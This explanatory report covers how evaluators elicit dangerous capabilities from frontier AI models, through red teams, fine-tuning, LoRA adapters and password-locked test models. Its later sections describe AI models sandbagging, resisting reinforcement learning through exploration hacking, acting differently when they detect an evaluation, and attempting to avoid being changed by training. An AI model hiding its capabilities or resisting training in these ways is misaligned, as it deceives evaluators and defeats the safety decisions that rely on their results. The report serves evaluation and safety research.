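# Red-teaming, hosted fine-tuning and LoRA adapters as ways of eliciting capabilities in frontier model evaluations

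## What capability elicitation is and how the three methods differ

Capability elicitation is the process of getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. It matters most when evaluators test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Developers, government institutes and outside research groups all run such tests, but a model that can do a task may still fail if the testers don't get the best out of it. To improve its performance, evaluators use red teams, who work on the model through prompts and tools, and further training. They often run this training through a hosted fine-tuning service, and often use a small add-on to the model known as a LoRA adapter.

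### Why a model fails a test

Suppose an evaluator gives a model fifty exercises from a computer-security competition, each of which requires breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string of text. The model solves two. It may lack the skill, but there are at least five other explanations, and the evaluator can't tell from the score alone which ones apply.

Refusal is the most obvious reason a model may score below its capability. Developers train their models to decline requests that look harmful, such as breaking into a computer. An evaluator who counts each refusal as a failure is measuring the model's willingness rather than its capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes it as good practice to check whether refusals explain a low score before treating the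 score as a limit on capability.

The evaluator may also have worded the question badly. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists prompting a model to plan or to split a task into parts as a standard way to improve its performance. A fault in the test software that cuts off half the instructions lowers performance just as a badly worded prompt does.

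Evaluations also commonly omit tools. A model, like a person, could hardly complete the security exercises without a command line. The institute's list includes a command line, a Python interpreter, internet access and an agent scaffold, which is a program that returns the results of each action to the model and prompts it for the next.

Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves an exercise on 5% of its tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one try, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts where the threat would allow them too, and gives coding as an example. An attacker who can see at once whether code works loses little by making fifty attempts, while someone following bad laboratory advice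 may not discover the error for weeks.

The last of the five is sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capability during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, uses the term for both the ability and the tendency to perform significantly differently in an evaluation than under real conditions. Sandbagging is harder to catch than refusal because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an incompetent one.

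The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance better elicitation would have obtained. If the model in the example solves two exercises at first and twenty once it has a command line and ten attempts at each, the first test had a gap of at least eighteen exercises. Nobody knows the full gap, since somebody may yet find a better method. Summarising other research, the AI Security Institute says the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. A range that wide is best read as an order of magnitude. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, reports that people have in numerous cases drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after the models were released.

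### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses test models that perform well only when the prompt contains a secret string, and it distinguishes between exhibiting and possessing a capability. In its terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, and a prompt that effectively supplies the capability does not count as reasonable.

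Their example is translating single words from French to English. An evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator. If the model then translates the words correctly, it had the capability all along. If the evaluator instead pastes a French–English dictionary into the prompt, correct translations no longer show this, because a model that knows no French could look the words up. Greenblatt and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could give the better answers but did not give them to everyone.

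A capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor when a prompt that elicits it exists but that party does not know the prompt. The model is not always what hides it; a company might conceal from an auditor what its model can do, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions.

The account is presented as informal, and the word "reasonable" leaves a lot to judgement. General advice on how to approach security exercises probably belongs with the translator prompt, while a hint that names the flaw in the practice system belongs with the dictionary. Many useful prompts fall between the two.

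The definition also covers only prompting, so, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it leaves out capabilities that a user could easily bring out by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further. This is a large omission for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) anyone can download. But it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has elicited a skill or taught it. A handful of examples may only show a model which kind of answer the evaluator wants, while a very large training run can teach it something new, and there is no agreed line between the two. The distinction may matter less for estimating risk, because if a plausible adversary could afford the same training, the danger exists whether the skill was latent or newly learned.

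In practice, evaluators use "elicitation" to mean more than uncovering abilities a model already has. The AI Security Institute describes unlocking *or enhancing* a model's latent abilities, though none of the techniques it lists changes the weights. Developers may also fine-tune the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that includes fine-tuning on the capability under test, along with prompts, scaffolds and tools, and that scales the effort to the resources of the relevant threat actors. The review gave the policy 75% on this point and called for more detail, such as how much computing power the fine-tuning would use.

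### What depends on the result

Developers base their precautions on these tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. The level at which a capability becomes that dangerous is called a capability threshold. The frameworks differ in detail, but the Frontier Model Forum finds that capability assessments play a similar role in all of them. Evaluators determine whether a model has any of the named capabilities, and the company uses the result to decide on safeguards or further development.

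OpenAI's version has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model, which could open up a qualitatively new kind of threat, also needs them during development.

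The decision begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model has crossed a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the model was under-elicited, OpenAI may then release it with the capability intact, because no finding obliges the company to add safeguards. Wrongly concluding that a model has a capability leads to extra testing and perhaps a delay. The Frontier Model Forum considers missing a capability the more serious mistake.

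OpenAI tests its models at the highest capability settings, with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if it plans to release the weights. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model can by itself require a new assessment, because customers can then do things that the earlier tests didn't cover.

In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The company believed that Astra, "with the right tools and access", could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A test that withheld those tools could easily have produced a lower rating. Two months later, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, and released it only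 to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the 2025 text may not fully match its current procedure. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), by December the company's leaders were proposing that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Elicitation is meant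 to bring out gains of this kind, so such a limit would still need to be accompanied by well-elicited tests.

### Red teams, training and access

A *red team* is a group of people, sometimes assisted by AI, who act as an adversary or misuser to find out what they can get a model to do. In basic red-teaming, they change only what goes into the model: the wording, worked examples, tools and scaffold. The results depend heavily on the team's expertise, since a virologist may see promise in a half-right answer that a programmer would discard. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the red team as a stand-in for the human adversary. On this view, a red team should be judged by how its skill and labour compare with the adversary's.

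A *helpful-only model* is a version of a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, so the red team does not have to get past refusals. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers keeping such versions only for assessment, on the grounds that ordinary safety training masks capabilities that even poorly resourced actors could reach through jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) or basic fine-tuning. Redwood Research considers a helpful-only model convenient because it can be used for many evaluations. However, helpful-only training may not remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The training will probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will show up during training. But a model that underperforms only on a few strategically important tasks might never do so during training, so the training might not correct it.

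*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, by adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, classes both SFT and red-teaming as behavioural techniques, though SFT modifies the model's weights rather than just prompting it. SFT needs good demonstrations, which are difficult to produce for tasks that few people can do. Even with good demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues note, the improvement may not carry over to other problems, or may take more examples than the evaluator has.

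*Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses scores instead of demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The security exercises suit RL because software can check whether the model has retrieved the right string. RL works poorly when the model almost never makes a good attempt, because training has little to reinforce.

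A *LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter* is a set of added matrices that an evaluator trains while the model's original weights stay fixed. The adapter has far fewer parameters than the model, so training it takes less memory than training the whole model. The evaluator can attach it for one test and remove it for the next.

*Hosted fine-tuning* is fine-tuning on a provider's servers through an interface, using the customer's data or training code. It lets evaluators train a model whose weights the developer will not share. Black-box access usually means access to a model's outputs only. White-box access also includes the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight in training. Grey-box access is between the two and includes either some of the internals or fine-tuning, so hosted fine-tuning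 is a form of grey-box access. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a helpful-only model still has black-box access, though to a more useful model.

These methods can be combined. LoRA is a way of training, and an evaluator can use it with SFT or RL. Hosting is a way of getting access to training, and a red team can use both. In the security example, a single evaluation might use all three methods. The team begins with prompts and tools, notices that the model repeatedly stops halfway through exercises, and writes two dozen demonstrations of completed ones. It uploads them to a hosted service, which runs SFT by training a LoRA adapter. The team then goes back to prompting, with the adapted model in the scaffold. If it had the weights, the team could train the same adapter on its own machines.

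The table sets out what each requires of the people running the evaluation.

| | People | Demonstrations or scoring rule | Compute | Access | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming with prompts and tools | Subject experts, skilled prompters | Neither, but the team must be able to judge answers | Running the model | Black-box | The input |
| Helpful-only model | The developer's training staff | The developer's own training data | Training, at the developer's cost | Black-box, once the developer provides it | The weights, before the evaluation starts |
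| SFT | Demonstration writers, training engineers | Demonstrations | Training, modest if demonstrations are few | Grey-box or white-box | The weights |
| RL | Task and scorer builders, training engineers | Scoring rule | Usually more than SFT, because the model must make many attempts | Grey-box or white-box | The weights |
| Hosted fine-tuning | As for SFT or RL, with less engineering | As for SFT or RL | The provider's machines | Grey-box | Weights that the provider keeps |
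| LoRA adapter | As for SFT or RL | As for SFT or RL | Less memory than training all the weights | Grey-box or white-box | Added weights only |

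## What an elicitation result can and cannot establish

Elicitation can show that a model is able to do a task, but when a model fails, the evaluator learns only that certain methods didn't work, and the model may still be able to do it. This is awkward for developers, who usually run these tests hoping to show that a model can't do something dangerous.

### Success and failure

A success sets a lower bound on what a model can do (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). That bound still needs checking, because the model may have memorised the solution during training, or faulty scoring software may have accepted a wrong answer. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do autonomously, advises evaluators to find specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages that match an existing solution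 verbatim, before discarding a high score.

It is also unclear how far a success carries over to the real world. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But the problems real attackers work on don't come from that set, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may do much better outside the test's constraints.

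Failures are much harder to interpret. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart recount that a later project gave the same model a new scaffold, with which it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% result had greatly understated what the model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. This seems right if the bound has to cover everything the model could ever do. Most safety decisions can rest on a narrower claim about what particular people could get the model to do with particular methods and resources. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, sought something similar when it invited research on reliable upper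 bounds "within available budgets".

A failure can support a narrower claim if several assumptions hold:

- The test tasks resemble the real harm, or are easier, so that a model that fails them would fail at the real thing too.
- The evaluators elicit at least as well as the people or circumstances they want the result to cover.
- Methods don't improve much after the test.
- The model isn't still holding back once elicitation is finished.
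- The evaluators make enough attempts to rule out bad luck.

### Two purposes of elicitation

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a model might do when inputs in deployment trigger behaviour that testing did not. A developer needs the first if it worries about terrorists using its chatbot, and the second if it worries that a model it uses to write code for its own systems might hide security flaws there.

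In both cases, the developer tests with a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the person or model it represents. A red team can stand in for human adversaries. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled person for person. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. This argument holds even if the model has abilities that neither group would ever find.

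Evaluators' failure to elicit a capability is less convincing evidence that stronger adversaries would also fail. A government may have more money and expertise than the evaluators, and outsiders can't easily check this because the relevant information is classified. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators can gain an advantage by using models without safety training, or by fine-tuning, if attackers can do neither. But evaluators lose most of this advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

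The adversary's methods will also improve. Redwood Research concedes that no red team can represent the machine-learning research community and whatever it may invent. It therefore limits its argument to a period when the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and proposes repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This is feasible when the model runs only on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, a later test may reveal a danger when it is too late to withdraw the model.

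A red team is a poor substitute when the concern is unknown inputs. Suppose a model underperforms on dangerous tasks unless it sees a pattern that convinces it that it is in real use, and that pattern is found only in months of genuine company email. The team's contractors could be better than any terrorist at writing prompts and still never produce the pattern, because they don't know what to imitate. Hiring another hundred would help very little. Comparing the team's skills with an adversary's doesn't help either, since no adversary is writing the inputs.

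### Whether training solves the problem of unknown inputs

An evaluator who trains the model may not need to know the trigger. The evaluator trains the model to perform well on the test inputs rather than searching for an input that makes it perform well.

Redwood Research sets out an argument for training a model on one set of dangerous tasks and measuring it on another. If the model would underperform on the measured tasks, it should also underperform on the training tasks. That leads to a lower reward or a higher error, so training should remove the behaviour. The model's score on the measured tasks should then be close to its real ability.

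There is some reason to expect this to work. Developers can remove refusals with very few examples, and "do not sandbag" is about as simple a rule as "do not refuse". Also, if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, its weak results there may look suspicious beside its other scores, while ordinary training is more likely to correct underperformance on many tasks.

The argument is weakest when there are few tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for measurement. One of the measured tasks is collusion, in which models secretly cooperate against their overseers. A model might sandbag on collusion alone, and nothing in the training set would correct this. With thousands of similar tasks, a random split would probably put some collusion tasks in both sets, but evaluators rarely have that many dangerous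 tasks.

A model may also be able to distinguish human demonstrations from its own writing. It could then imitate the demonstrations accurately during training and still underperform when it writes a whole answer itself. One remedy is to insert human passages into the model's output at irregular points, so that it can't predict whose words come next.

The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* considers whether SFT gives an upper bound even when the training and test questions come from the same distribution. A model might choose its outputs so that training updates serve its own aims, which is a form of *gradient hacking*. Redwood Research thinks this would require highly advanced abilities and isn't sure it would work. It is more concerned about ordinary problems, such as having too few demonstrations.

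Training therefore handles unknown inputs better than more prompting does, but evaluators still have to argue that the model would have underperformed in training too. They may not be able to show this if they have only a few unusual tasks.

### When training should reveal a capability

Training should reveal a capability if evaluators have good demonstrations of it. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, fine-tuning on demonstrations will raise a model's performance to the quality of the demonstrations or to the limit of its ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. This assumes that there are enough examples and that the test tasks are similar to the training tasks.

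If an evaluator trains a model on a grandmaster's chess games and the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, its ability before training was probably below that level too. If the model plays like a grandmaster after training, it may have been able to play better than one all along, because the training didn't reward better play.

Without demonstrations, evaluators can use RL if they can score the model's attempts and the model succeeds often enough to give RL something to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the evaluator samples 16 attempts at each problem, only about 0.16% of those batches will contain a success. In experiments with password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a poor starting point slowed learning and sometimes prevented it.

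Human demonstrations are of limited use once a model's abilities exceed those of the people teaching it. Nobody can write examples of a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered. People can partly compensate by taking longer, perhaps spending a week demonstrating something the model does in five minutes. But a model's best approach may differ from a person's. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to work like the humans might do worse than one using its own methods.

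Scoring can fail too. If graders can't tell an excellent research plan from a merely plausible one, training will reward plausibility, and the model may learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. Other tasks produce clear results, but too slowly. If each attempt needs a week-long experiment, a laboratory running one at a time would take about 19 years to score a thousand attempts, while software can often score a thousand programming exercises in an afternoon.

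The remaining difficulty is that a model may deliberately avoid the behaviour that would earn a reward, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. In Redwood Research's example, a model discovers an unknown flaw in Linux while reading code in its initial training, and evaluators later reward it for breaking into a Linux machine. If the model never uses the flaw, RL has no success to reinforce, and the evaluators may conclude that the model lacks the skill.

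Resisting RL by avoiding rewarded behaviour is easiest when the model already knows which action to avoid and is very unlikely to take it by accident. A model that doesn't know what will succeed may stumble on the right approach and earn the reward anyway. Evaluators can counter this resistance by suggesting strategies and checking that the model tries them, or by using SFT to produce some early successes for RL to build on. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built test models that resisted RL in this way, and SFT on good examples recovered the hidden ability. But SFT needs demonstrations, and evaluators often turn to RL because they have none.

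### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

If a model succeeds only after training, it may have learned the skill during the evaluation. Redwood Research warns that attempts to overcome exploration hacking could accidentally teach a model things it didn't previously know.

Evaluators can reduce the risk that training teaches a model a new capability, rather than revealing one it already had, by making the training tasks different from the measured ones. If the tasks are too similar, even an old, weak model may show the measured behavior after training. Redwood Research suggests that a developer could probably train GPT-2, a model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. This wouldn't show that GPT-2 could do so before training. But making the tasks very different increases another risk, that the model might sandbag only on the measured tasks and training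 would never correct it.

When an evaluation is meant to bound what people could do with a model, an ability taught during elicitation still counts if a real adversary could teach it too. METR recommends measuring what a model could do after plausible improvements, because somebody might steal the weights, the developer might publish them, or an employee might modify the model.

Suppose an evaluator makes a model dangerous with 500 demonstrations from published textbooks and $20,000 of computing. If the weights are public, a criminal group could do the same. Had the demonstrations come from classified records instead, most groups couldn't repeat the training. If outsiders can only send prompts to the model, someone would have to steal it before training it this way, so the developer also has to consider how likely a theft is.

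When the goal is a generalization bound, an ability that the model learned from the training can overstate the danger, because the deployed model won't have had that training. The result may still be useful as an upper limit. If the model fails even after training that meets the conditions above, the untrained version probably can't do the task either.

### Attempts as a resource

An adversary who can't train a model can still ask it again. Evaluators use *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, as in the earlier example of a model with a 5% success rate. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, then

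pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on each attempt independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about a 22% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100.

A run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 1% success rate will fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there might report that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

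In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A model may misinterpret a problem in the same way every time, so the hundredth attempt adds much less than the formula implies. However, a person who uses each failure to improve the next prompt can raise *p*.

The value of *p* also varies between tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 4% of its attempts at half the tasks in a test and can't do the other half at all. Its average success rate is 2%, and the formula with *p* = 0.02 gives 87% of tasks solved after 100 attempts at each, but the model will have solved about 49%. Evaluators should therefore measure repeated attempts on each task where they can.

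Repeated runs also matter when a developer wants to show that a model is below a threshold. An example evaluation protocol from METR (2024) reports large differences between runs with identical agents and prompts, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If the developer needs to be 95% confident and the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, METR tells it to rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, correcting for the choice of when to stop. If the developer does not get the interval below the threshold this way, it should treat the model as above the threshold.

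### METR's elicitation guidelines

No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and training method. METR's elicitation guidelines therefore ask evaluators to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve, without doing all of it. Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best available scaffold. They then improve the model's performance on development tasks and keep a separate set of tasks for the final test. As they go, they sort the failures by how easily more work would fix them.

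METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals, software bugs, and a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious bad habit. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also recognises *tradeoffs*, where a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. A very careful model may run out of budget on a long task, but telling it to check less could introduce mistakes on other tasks.

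During development, the evaluators try to fix spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. In the final test, they must correct any remaining spurious failures or count those runs as successes. Real failures still count as failures if the evaluators made a good-faith effort to fix that type during development. The evaluators can either correct tradeoffs in the final test or try to fix them in development and accept whatever failures remain.

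Suppose the model solves 20 of the 50 security exercises from earlier in the final test. The evaluators read the transcripts of the other 30. In eight, the model stopped halfway and suggested that a person finish the job. In the other 22, it misunderstood how the practice system worked, which the evaluators had already tried to fix. Counting the eight as successes gives a score of 28. This may be too high, since the model might have failed later in some of those runs, but for a safety decision, risking an overestimate is better than counting all eight as failures.

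The developer then adds a *safety margin* for improvements that the test didn't capture. If its threshold is 35 exercises and it expects better tools to add as many as ten, it should treat a model that scores 28 as having crossed the threshold. Redwood Research likewise accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin covers the shortfall. The size of the margin is hard to choose, and it will depend heavily on judgement until there are better answers to questions such as how quickly the returns to further elicitation diminish and whether SFT reliably corrects for sandbagging. Open Philanthropy listed both as open questions when it invited research proposals.

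METR asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and succeed with one by luck. An outside reviewer can check the transcripts for whether the evaluators handled failures properly, and ideally another team later tries to beat their score. When METR published the guidelines in 2024, it hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

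## Controlled experiments on models with hidden capabilities

Evaluators usually can't tell how well an elicitation method has worked, because they don't know the best score the model could have reached. Researchers avoid this problem by deliberately hiding a known ability in a model, usually behind a password, and measuring how much of it they can recover without the password.

### Measuring recovery

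Before elicitation begins, the researchers test the password-locked model twice. Its score without the password is the locked score, which is all that an unsuspecting evaluator would see. Its score with the password shows what it can do. After trying an elicitation method, they test the model again without the password and calculate how much of the gap the method closed:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

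If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 56% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered (56 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.9 of the gap between the locked score and the password score.

The share can exceed 1, because training may teach the model something new or bring out ability that the password doesn't. The share is unreliable when the gap is small. If the password adds only five points, a two-point fluctuation between test runs changes the share by 0.4. The password must not help with the task itself, or the gap will include the effect of that help.

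### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024 to find out when fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting doesn't. For their coding experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on solutions written by GPT-4. This produced the *strong policy*, the standard of answer that the locked model would hide. They then trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong policy, and used its poor imitations as the *weak policy*. Without this training, Pythia-1B often made no meaningful attempt at a problem.

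To make the locked model, the researchers went back to the original DeepSeek model and trained it on both kinds of answer, so that it gave strong answers when the password was in the prompt and weak ones when it wasn't. It had the programming skill of a 7-billion-parameter model, but to anyone without the password it looked about as good as the small model.

The researchers used 3,837 coding problems and repeated the experiment on three other tasks: MATH, a set of 12,500 mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 15,439 questions; and a task in which the model had to explain what was wrong with a faulty program. They kept separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing, so that a model couldn't score well by remembering answers from its elicitation training.

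The experimenters then tried to unlock the models with SFT. Because a real evaluator wouldn't know which style of answer a model finds easiest to imitate, the experimenters took most of their demonstrations from sources other than the strong policy. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if they trained on it many times, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, they needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise.

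One worked example is not enough to teach programming, so the single-demonstration result is good evidence that the training elicited a skill the model already had. Because the method needs only one demonstration, an evaluator who can write one good answer to a long task can try it in an afternoon.

Unlocking also spread beyond the problems in the demonstrations. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others just as well, and training on one level of difficulty did the same for other levels. When a single model had locks on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped to unlock the other. On MMLU the effect varied by subject. Unlocking even spread between subjects that had different passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with, letting the models do somewhat better without the password than they should have.

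Training on demonstrations worked well only when they came from problems on which the model was underperforming. When experimenters trained a model on a subject in which it had never learned to hide its ability, it mostly kept underperforming on the subjects in which it had. This matters a great deal for evaluators who have demonstrations only for harmless tasks.

### Where demonstrations and rewards fell short

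Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often got the problems wrong. The locked models ended up outperforming Llama-7B but often remained well below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. The researchers note that this weakens what one can conclude from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

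The models that criticised code also failed to recover their full performance, even when trained on good reference critiques. Their strong policy had come partly from RL and was better than anything a model could learn by imitating those critiques. Recovery was almost complete when the experimenters used the strong policy's own critiques as demonstrations, but an evaluator would rarely have these.

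They then tried RL, which can be used when people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In *expert iteration*, the model answered 640 problems, a scorer picked the best 64 answers, and the experimenters trained the model on those. They ran 50 rounds of this, which required 32,000 scored answers. In *iterated DPO*, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and they trained it to prefer the better one, over 12 rounds. They had trouble getting PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, to work at all.

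Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and criticism. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward because it was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the subject. RL also failed completely on a model that had learned to output random text. Giving partial credit sped up training somewhat but didn't change the overall results. Starting with SFT on middling demonstrations often helped more.

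### Models that resist reinforcement learning

The locked models in these experiments imitated a weak model's attempts at the problems rather than avoiding success, so they occasionally solved one by chance. Jang and colleagues studied what happens when a model underperforms more systematically. They tried to unlock Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, using an RL algorithm called GRPO.

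GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares each one with the rest of the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes an attempt more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it earns more than the average reward for that problem. If all the attempts earn the same reward, that problem provides no training signal. A model can therefore resist training by earning the same reward on every attempt at a problem.

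The effect was clear on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. One version of the model had learned to pick wrong answers. Its choices varied, some were correct, and RL raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another version had learned to pick the shortest answer. Its attempts at a given question tended to be all correct or all incorrect, which left little to learn from. Its accuracy didn't rise, even though it followed its rule less consistently than the first version did (about 80% of the time, compared with about 95%).

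The researchers also built models that underperformed only under certain conditions. One wrote faulty code when a program imported Inspect, the AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. It passed about 65% of its tests without that import and about 20% with it. RL could restore the coding ability after a short period of lock training but not after a longer one, even though the model still coded normally in programs without the import.

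Another model answered biology questions using a search tool. When a tag marked a question as part of an evaluation, the model made useless searches, such as looking for "biology studies" when the question was about a particular virus. Although RL rewarded correct answers, the model got better at questions without the tag and worse at those with it. A developer who mixed the two kinds of question and looked only at the overall score might have thought the training was going well.

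SFT undid both locks quickly. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy in the evaluation setting from 80% to 98%. The coding model took about 100 steps, using demonstrations from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family. Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's high-quality answers, whereas many of the Llama-7B demonstrations that gave poor results were wrong. If evaluators can filter out bad answers, they may not need a demonstrator as capable as the model under test.

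The scoring method also affected the results. A program may pass three of its ten tests on one attempt and four on the next, so RL can reward the better attempt even when both programs are bad. Jang and colleagues found that models had more difficulty resisting RL on tasks scored this way than on multiple-choice questions. Evaluators should probably give partial credit where they can, although it helped less in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

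It took a lot of work to make these models resist RL. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks, a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while one that had been trained to underperform through RL kept underperforming for more than 500. The experiments also cover only one family of models and one implementation of GRPO, and a stronger training method might have recovered the hidden capabilities. Still, they show that RL can fail to elicit an ability a model has.

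Jang and colleagues also tested whether existing models would try this without special training. They told frontier models that the models were undergoing RL, and varied how much else the prompt explained. With the fullest instructions, which included a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Models told only that they were in training mostly answered honestly, or gave wrong answers to avoid revealing something harmful.

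In a variation on this test, 12 models found the information in files while working. Another model classed 17.9% of their responses as attempts to avoid being changed by training when the files revealed the least, and 23.3% when they revealed the most. Many of the models reasoned about their situation but then answered normally. Resisting RL takes sustained underperformance, so occasional deliberate bad answers would probably not be enough.

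### An auditing game

In all these experiments, the people doing the elicitation knew that the model was hiding something, which a real evaluator doesn't know. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest to test whether this knowledge makes a difference (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team had trained two sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign models built on various base models, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion.

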